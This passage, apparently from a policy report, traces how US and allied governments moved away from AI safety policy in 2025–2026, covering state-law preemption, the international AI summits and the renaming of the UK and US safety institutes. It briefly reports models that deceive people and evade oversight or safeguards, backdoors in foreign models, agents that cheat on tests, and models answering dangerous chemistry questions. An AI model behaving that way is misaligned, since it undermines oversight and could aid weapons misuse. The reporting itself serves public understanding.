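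The vote showed that the Senate would not wipe out all state AI laws without replacing them, but it didn't show that 99 senators wanted frontier safety rules, which most of them had never been willing to write. Blackburn and the governors were mainly defending child protection, artists and the rights of states. Cruz himself was among the 99, since by then his compromise had collapsed and nobody gained by defending it.

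Republican lawmakers tried again in the autumn to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, November 2025), but they failed to get the language into the annual defence bill.

### The December 2025 order on state laws

On 11 December Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he described Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". He also complained that fifty different sets of state rules are expensive to follow, especially for start-ups, that some state laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some states regulate business outside their borders.

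The last complaint is the most persuasive. A developer sells more or less the same model everywhere and can't easily train one version for Colorado and another for Texas. Legislators in the strictest state may therefore set the rules for the whole country, although people elsewhere never elected them. People who believe AI needs consistent national rules have some reason to sympathize with this complaint.

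Congress could end the patchwork of state laws by passing a national standard. Trump asked for one, but he wanted it to be "minimally burdensome", and he moved against state laws before it existed. The argument about start-ups is weak for frontier AI, because laws such as California's place their main duties on the largest developers.

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Trump used the powers he did have:

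- **Litigation.** The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **A list.** The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution.
- **Broadband money.** Commerce also had 90 days to declare states with such laws ineligible for some of the remaining money in a $42.45 billion broadband programme, as far as federal law allowed.
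- **Other grants.** Agencies had to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or that promised not to enforce it.
- **Federal regulators.** The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

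Eleven months after ending the only federal reporting requirement for frontier AI models, Trump asked regulators to consider a new one so that it would override the states' requirements.

Trump also told his advisers to draft a law for Congress, and promised that it would not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI. He placed no such limit on the task force.

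### What the order had achieved by late 2026

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on 9 January 2026, within the deadline. The Justice Department made its first constitutional challenge in an AI case in April, according to Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle as diversity fight*, by intervening in a lawsuit that Musk's company xAI had filed against Colorado. The suit challenged the one state law that Trump had criticised by name, which required developers of AI used in decisions such as hiring and health care to take reasonable care against discrimination. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* described the intervention as a direct confrontation with the state.

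The Justice Department's legal argument was narrow. It alleged that Colorado's law violated equal protection by exempting uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). It did not adopt one of xAI's claims, also made by Trump, that Colorado was regulating business beyond its borders. The court let the department join the case. But even a complete victory on equal protection would have little effect on a law that requires frontier developers to publish safety plans or report accidents, because such a law doesn't classify people by race or sex.

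In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that a federal judge was considering whether to block the ban. The case also had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and opposing the ban was awkward for an administration that had promised to respect child safety rules.

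In a memorandum of 13 October 2026, Todd Blanche, Bondi's successor, merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force. (The name follows Trump's September order that agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).) The new body took over the old one's staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, but its main purpose is to coordinate action against hostile states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists six functions, one of which includes civil lawsuits brought by the department. The department can still sue states, but it no longer has a team that works only on those lawsuits.

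The administration moved even more slowly on broadband funding. The rules were due in March 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told senators to expect them in June, and in June Arielle Roth, the official in charge, told the House they would come "this summer", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). On 3 September, her agency released some of the money for connecting homes that still lacked service. It postponed the guidance that will cover other uses and must name the states that lose access because of their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). The next day, the agency said this guidance was not coming right away, Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*.

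The threat was large because about $21 billion was left in the programme. But the delay held up money for every state, whatever its AI laws. New Hampshire alone was waiting for nearly $200 million. Keith (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, that Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Jeanne Shaheen had led a letter from six senators demanding the guidance.

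The threat of losing grants may have led some state legislators to drop or soften bills, even if it was never carried out, but any such fear was far from universal. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a federal framework on AI, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) summarises the letter as calling for compulsory safety tests and incident reports, and for a ban on federal preemption of state AI laws.

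An act of Congress was still Trump's best hope of a lasting result, but Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, which made an act on his terms less likely. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was by then reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had written with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report relayed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). States could then pass stricter laws, which Trump had spent a year trying to prevent.

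## How did the international AI summits move away from safety?

The UK started a series of international summits in November 2023 to discuss AI safety. The agenda had already widened by the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, when Biden was still president. At the third, in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told world leaders that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He was speaking three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, and he gets much of the credit or blame for the summits' change of subject.

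Governments issued a non-binding declaration at each of the four summits. The declarations differ considerably in what governments were willing to endorse.

| Summit | Hosts and aims | Who signed | Catastrophic risk | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | UK: safe development of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control | No sums in the declaration |
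| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | South Korea and UK: safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; China signed neither text | "Severe risks" from weapons and from models that evade oversight | No sums in the declarations |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | France, with India: innovation, investment, sustainability and access | About 60 countries and international bodies, including China but not the US or UK | Safety as one general aim among several | Twelve-figure pledges |
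| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | India: sharing the benefits of AI | About 90 countries and international bodies, including the US, UK and China | No mention | Between $200 billion and more than $250 billion in pledges |

### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK called the first summit to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The declaration that countries agreed there, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), covers both main routes to catastrophe: misuse of the most capable models and "unintended issues of control" for developers. Governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The summit's main diplomatic achievement was getting both China and the United States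 to agree to the declaration.

Besides catastrophic risk, the Bletchley Declaration covered bias, privacy, the digital divide and the need for "pro-innovation" regulation. It mentioned investment once, as a reason to understand the risks quickly.

China was also missing from the most practical part of the summit. On the second day, ten countries and the EU discussed safety testing with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

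The UK and South Korea left the word "safety" out of the Seoul summit's title. Their plans, announced beforehand in the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, still put safety first but added talks on spreading the benefits of AI and advancing innovation. Leaders then declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity were "interrelated goals". Their short declaration does not mention catastrophic harm.

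The day after the leaders issued their text in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a second statement that was more specific about extreme risks than anything from Bletchley. The leaders' text alone would suggest that the retreat from safety had already begun. Both texts appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers recognised that a model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that a model might escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

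Ministers at the Seoul summit planned to work out the thresholds at which AI risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. Their statement gave six paragraphs to safety, four to innovation and three to inclusivity. Companies also made safety promises at the summit. techUK's *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit* reports that ten countries agreed to launch a network of AI safety institutes.

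The Seoul agenda was broader than Bletchley's and also covered loss of control in more detail. Adding innovation to the programme did not require dropping the frontier risks.

### What France wanted from its summit

The countries at Bletchley had looked ahead to "future international AI Safety Summits", but none of the three summits that followed had that title. France had chosen the name "AI Action Summit" more than five months before the US election. Leaders were already using it in the Seoul Declaration of 21 May 2024.

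France had changed its mind about regulation even earlier. In late 2023, around the time it signed the Bletchley Declaration, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, as Kraus recounts. France itself had proposed bringing those models under the act about 18 months earlier. In between, it had gained an AI company of its own to protect. The French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that the act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much.

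President Emmanuel Macron hosted the summit with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, on 10 and 11 February 2025. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) lists Macron's central themes as innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and making AI accessible to all. The organisers hoped to attract money to Europe's AI sector and make the region a credible contender against the US and China, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). A background note from the French presidency described a coalition of European companies that would prepare the ground for "tomorrow's international artificial intelligence champions" (Élysée, 2025).

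Kraus puts the investments announced in Paris at twelve figures, or at least a hundred billion. Macron also promoted France's electricity supply to companies that needed power for their data centres. France relies heavily on nuclear power, and he joked that it would "plug, baby, plug" where the United States would "drill, baby, drill".

Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists five themes in the summit's joint statement: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. France, India and Germany launched a platform for public interest AI. According to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, joined a coalition to reduce AI's environmental footprint. The work on thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul was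 not one of the five themes, although it could have fit under "trust in AI".

The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the EU's member states had voted to endorse the statement by 6 February. Vance spoke five days later, so his speech can't explain the statement's contents, though American diplomats may have influenced earlier drafts.

### What Vance said in Paris

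Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said in the best-known line of the speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. He made four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the US wanted to be other countries' partner of choice.
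- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- American AI had to be free of ideological bias and must not become a tool of censorship.
- AI would make workers more productive and would never replace human beings.

He also argued that the people who ask most insistently for regulation are often the companies that already dominate the market. When one of them requests safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or only the company. That's a sensible question to ask of any industry, but it doesn't settle whether a particular rule is good. Large AI companies also don't always want regulation, and had resisted California's SB 1047 the year before.

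The two European laws that Vance criticised by name had little to do with frontier safety. The Digital Services Act deals with online content, and the General Data Protection Regulation with personal data. He complained that they imposed huge compliance costs and fines on American companies, and warned that the US "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also brought up the historically inaccurate pictures from AI image generators. Like Trump's campaign, he treated safety, content moderation and political bias as more or less one subject.

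Vance did warn of dangers from abroad. Without naming China, he told countries that buying cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to keep adversaries from getting AI capabilities that threatened everyone. Senators had used the same security framing in their 2024 roadmap.

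The R Street Institute's commentary *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation. Vance left after his speech and missed Macron's closing address, according to DW. Macron agreed with Vance about cutting red tape but thought trustworthy AI still needed regulation.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign

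The US government gave no formal reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement, the Law Gazette noted. It had reportedly questioned the wording, which was said to include references to "sustainable and inclusive AI", according to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025). This is plausible given Vance's comments on ideology and regulation.

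The UK did explain its refusal to sign, and its complaint was almost the opposite. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The UK agreed with much of the text and signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Baroness Twycross, a minister, repeated the explanation almost word for word in a letter to a fellow peer five months later (Twycross (2025)).

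Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC it was hard to see what the government disagreed with in the statement. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, thought the refusal might have been mostly a signal to markets and trading partners. It pointed out that the government still planned legal limits on the most powerful AI systems and had just introduced a code of practice on AI cybersecurity.

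The British objection is less convincing because the UK did not apply it consistently. A year later, the UK endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention national security and is no clearer about governance. The US also endorsed it. This makes the official British explanation look incomplete, though it doesn't prove that the UK was following Washington in 2025.

### Did Paris abandon safety or widen a narrow agenda?

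The Paris summit dismayed people who had worked for the first summit's agenda. Max Tegmark, whose organisation had published the pause letter, said that the process begun at Bletchley had been "guillotined". Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, described Paris as ostensibly part of the same series, "just with a radical change of focus" (*Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*).

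Others thought the change was overdue. Three scholars at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI called the statement a "welcome shift" away from the earlier focus on safety (Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*). Many more people will probably lose a job to AI or pay higher electricity bills because of it than will ever be exposed to an AI-designed virus. Most governments have no frontier AI company to regulate, but their citizens could benefit from the technology. Paris was also the first of these summits to discuss how much energy AI uses, according to the BBC.

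MacCarthy (2025), a Georgetown professor, argues in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* that extinction is a science-fiction fear that distracts governments from the risks he considers real, namely biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. He was pleased that the Paris summit largely ignored the risk of losing control of AI, and that the UK renamed its AI safety institute soon afterwards.

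But the dangers MacCarthy calls real were already on the Bletchley agenda. Governments there singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned disinformation in the same sentence. He also writes that Seoul dealt with safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns", which is hard to reconcile with a ministerial statement that has chapters on innovation and inclusivity. The Paris summit might have suited him if it had dropped only loss of control. But the UK's stated complaint was that the text didn't adequately address national security, which includes the weapons and cyberattacks he calls real dangers.

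Both readings are therefore partly right. Paris widened the agenda, and the work on jobs, energy and access was real. But governments at Seoul had discussed these subjects alongside detailed warnings about weapons and loss of control, so dropping the warnings at Paris was a choice.

The Trump administration objected to the safety agenda, and apparently to much of what France put in its place. The Journal reported that Vance's remarks contrasted sharply with a summit largely devoted to disinformation and the public interest.

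### What New Delhi restored and dropped

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that many had hoped the summit would help countries other than the US and China shape AI, but described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Fortune's headline put the investment at $200 billion, while India's technology minister claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments alone (NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*). Both figures are for promised investment, and the minister had a strong incentive to give a high one.

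The New Delhi declaration was the first summit text since Bletchley that the US, the UK and China all agreed to. Fortune counted 88 countries and international organisations behind it, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave 91. Russia and Iran also endorsed it.

The declaration contains few demands. The version published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety" or "risk". It also omits "inclusive" and "sustainable", even though its main theme is sharing the benefits of AI. If the reports about American objections in Paris were right, omitting these words may have made it easier for the United States to agree.

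The part of the New Delhi declaration closest to the Bletchley agenda is a short section on "secure and trusted AI". In it, governments agreed that it was important to understand "potential security aspects", but didn't name any. They also recognised a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, which could be useful to countries that can't afford to develop their own. Ministers in Seoul had accepted that governments had a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models, whereas governments in New Delhi recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that "enable innovation".

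Governments promised at Bletchley to meet again in 2024, and in Seoul they said they looked forward to the next summit in Paris. The New Delhi Declaration calls for continued cooperation but names no next summit.

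## What changed when the AI safety institutes were renamed?

Three days after Vance's speech in Paris, the British government dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. The US Commerce Department did the same to the American one in June 2025. The institutes were among the few things governments had built since 2023, and both continued their work after the name changes. By late 2026 the British institute had been promised much more money and was briefing the prime minister directly. The American one was still testing unreleased models, but it had a tiny budget and no permanent head, and officials made some of their biggest decisions about frontier AI largely without it.

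### What the institutes did under their first names

The British institute grew out of the taskforce that received £100 million in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* gives its two earlier names as the Foundation Model Taskforce and the Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Officials quoted I.J. Good, a mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing, on why it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously.

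The AI Safety Institute was to evaluate four kinds of risk: misuse, effects on society, weaknesses in the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control. Almost eight months after it began as a taskforce, it reported that it had 23 technical researchers and had begun pre-release testing of advanced models. It had also hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its research on societal impacts.

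The Biden administration announced the US institute on 1 November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its remit was in some ways wider than the British institute's. Besides developing safety tests, it was to work on authenticating AI-generated content, reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, was still emphasising watermarks in March 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with the institute on safety evaluations.

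In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release to assess what the models could do and how well the companies had limited the risks. MacCarthy, who dislikes talk of extinction, called these assessments informative. The companies took part voluntarily, and after Trump ended the reporting duty, voluntary agreements became the main way for federal officials to learn what an unreleased American model could do.

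### Did Britain change the work or only the name?

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle's examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

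Kyle added a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child abuse. He also promised closer work with intelligence and defence organisations, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. He said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", even though he was announcing a new team and a new focus. He maintained this position ten days later, when Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name "better reflects" the priorities the staff had always had. In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country,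 whether open or closed.

Kyle had an obvious reason to play down the change, and "societal impacts", one of the institute's four original subjects, could easily have included bias. But the institute didn't drop the whole subject. Its scientists went on to run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, which they published in *Science*, and the AI Security Institute still featured the study on its home page in October 2026. Persuasion has some relevance to security, but a body devoted to weapons and crime would be unlikely to study it first.

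British ministers still mentioned risks from AI systems themselves after the renaming. The February announcement alone could reasonably have suggested that Britain had dropped the subject of loss of control, since none of its examples involved it. In both texts of 24 February, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, and said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In October 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, included "risks from autonomous systems" in the institute's research, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

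The institute's spending is better evidence of what changed than the ministers' words. In February 2026, a year after it dropped "safety" from its name, the AI Security Institute announced grants for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The institute and its partners had raised £27 million for this work. Few kinds of research bear more directly on the 2023 worry about loss of control.

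Critics had two main complaints. The first was that the best-known public body testing AI would no longer concentrate on discrimination. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* relayed a jibe from The Register, a technology news site, that Britons could enjoy their "biased, racist AI" so long as they didn't use it for terrorism or sex crimes. The jibe is unfair to Kyle's other programmes, but the critics were right about the change in the institute's focus.

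The second complaint came from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. The renamed institute was partnering with the defence laboratory just as AI companies were selling their models for military use. Khlaaf feared that "under the banner of security" it would evaluate these systems superficially and clear them before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. Her concern about independence is serious, but it applied just as much under the old name. The institute has always relied on companies to hand over their models, and on the day of the renaming the government also signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

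### What the United States told its institute to do

The Trump administration nearly kept the word "safety" in the institute's name. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to use that name and a draft press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. At an awards ceremony the same week, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people needed somewhere to ask, "Is this a safe model?", and that the government would not regulate it, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

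On 3 June, Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". He then gave the centre a list of duties that was mostly about national security:

- It would keep making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
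- It would assess AI from rival countries, including whether foreign models contain backdoors or other hidden malicious behaviour.
- It would represent American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help ensure US dominance of international standards.

The list omits discrimination, privacy and the authentication of AI-generated content. It also omits loss of control, which Biden's order had covered. The word "demonstrable" probably mattered here, because a tester can show that a model finds software flaws, but in mid-2025 it was much harder to demonstrate that one might escape its developers' control.

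The biggest change was the duty to resist foreign rules. It added trade diplomacy to the work of a scientific body that measures what models can do. Under Biden, the institute had also worked internationally, but mainly by talking to allies about common ground for companies that operate across borders.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, was nonetheless pleased. He called the new centre "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He thought lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and authority.

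The testing continued. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST had renegotiated earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Companies often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers could see what a model could do when it didn't refuse. Experts from other agencies could join the evaluations, and the agreements allowed classified testing.

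In March 2026 the centre also took on a new kind of testing, agreeing to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI tools before agencies use them. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that it was unclear whether this would include checks for the "woke" bias that Trump had banned from federal purchases. If it does, the centre will again be judging models for bias, but using a different definition of it.

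A chemistry benchmark published in October 2026 shows that the names could matter little to the people doing the work. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, began its partnership with the institute in February 2025, when "safety" was still in the institute's name. Government officials chose chemistry as the subject, and the partnership produced DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes.

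Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached around 67 percent. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Even models that identified a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

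By then the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), adopted after Trump told agencies in September to say "super intelligence". The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those Lutnick listed in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". This change was cosmetic, which makes the one in 2025 look more substantial.

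### Money, leaders and published reports

The American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) put American funding at about $15 million because it included half of a two-year loan. By its count, the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both estimates imply that the British institute receives roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, though the UK has far fewer frontier companies to test.

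In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than the taskforce's initial funding. The pledge followed a series of security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which probably contributed more to the increase than the renaming did.

US lawmakers discussed giving the centre $100 million, but a House spending rule limited the funding in one bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, to $20 million. The bill would also write the centre's role into law, as senators had tried to do in 2024.

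The centre also kept losing its leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reported that this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and the Commerce Department did not explain why, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, has been the centre's acting director since then.

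The British institute's leadership also changed, though less chaotically. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, gave up both jobs at the end of September for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). The Business and Trade Committee (2026) of the House of Commons complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

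Influence is harder to measure. The US centre employs some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But the Commerce Department's decision in June 2026 to put export controls on two powerful Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. The centre seems to have tested at least one of the models days beforehand, but Transformer found little sign that the results had affected the decision. Transformer also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their models credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none.

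In the same month, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The centre still published some work. NIST's page on the centre lists a research post about AI agents that cheat on tests and an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. That assessment either came out just before the halt or was an exception to it. NIST also lists an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, a joint exercise with the British institute, and new guidance on handling incidents while companies train and test advanced models.

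The British institute has studied the same two Chinese models, which anyone can download. It found that their cyber abilities were similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. American companies' safeguards may therefore delay a criminal by only half a year, until a downloadable model with similar abilities is released.

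In November two former US officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the American centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that officials might alter or bury inconvenient findings. Others hoped the centre would gain prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, but a centre that can't publish freely has few ways to show that nobody has interfered with its results.

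### Was the old name misleading?

MacCarthy welcomed the British change because he thought the word "safety" had made the institutes sound preoccupied with human extinction. In his view, they had been working on real dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks all along. He wanted them to keep testing for bias, which he also considers a real risk.

In the United States, "AI safety" had become associated with "woke AI", which made a body that Biden had created under that label easy to attack. The new name may have helped the American institute survive, as people who see the change as cosmetic tend to believe. That would explain why an administration so hostile to Biden's order kept the testing. There is no direct proof of this, though, and any protection the name gave did not extend to the centre's directors or its reports.

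The British institute's remit included loss of control from the beginning, so "safety" was never a misleading word for it. "Security" is arguably more misleading, because it suggests hackers, terrorists and hostile states, and much of what the institute now worries about would be dangerous even without them.

The international network of institutes, which governments launched at Seoul, has also dropped "safety" from its name. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which no longer indicates why governments wanted the measurements. The change probably makes membership easier for an American agency whose government distrusts the term "safety". The network has continued to publish on how to measure advanced AI.

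On 30 November 2026 the British institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which raised concerns that would have been familiar to ministers at Bletchley. De Zoete and Burnikell, the institute's directors, told Burnham, prime minister since July, that they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

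Burnham responded by offering the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations. He also gave it the job of publishing details of new international standards for the G20, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The American centre is still instructed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation and secure US dominance of international standards. The two institutes, which tested o1 together in 2024, may soon be on opposite sides of negotiations over those standards.

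## Did governments outside the United States follow its retreat?

By the end of 2025, Canada's AI bill had lapsed, Australia had dropped its plan for compulsory guardrails, Britain had not produced the frontier AI bill it had promised, and the European Commission was proposing to postpone part of the AI Act. Trump had been back in office for less than a year, but the timing alone does not show that other governments copied him or gave in to him.

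Governments that changed course before the US election of November 2024 were not reacting to Trump's second term. Those that changed later may have been, or may have had their own reasons. Their public explanations are only partial evidence, because governments rarely admit to yielding to pressure. The policy each government gave up also matters, because delaying a rule on hiring software is a retreat from AI regulation but not from frontier AI safety policy.

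### France and Mistral in 2023

France turned against strict rules for general-purpose models a year before Trump won. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of these models to the draft AI Act. On 9 November, a week after the Bletchley summit, officials from the member states met to discuss the plan, and some objected to regulating the models at all. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in its note *AI Act at risk* (2023), blamed a sudden reversal by Germany, France and Italy under pressure from their own AI companies.

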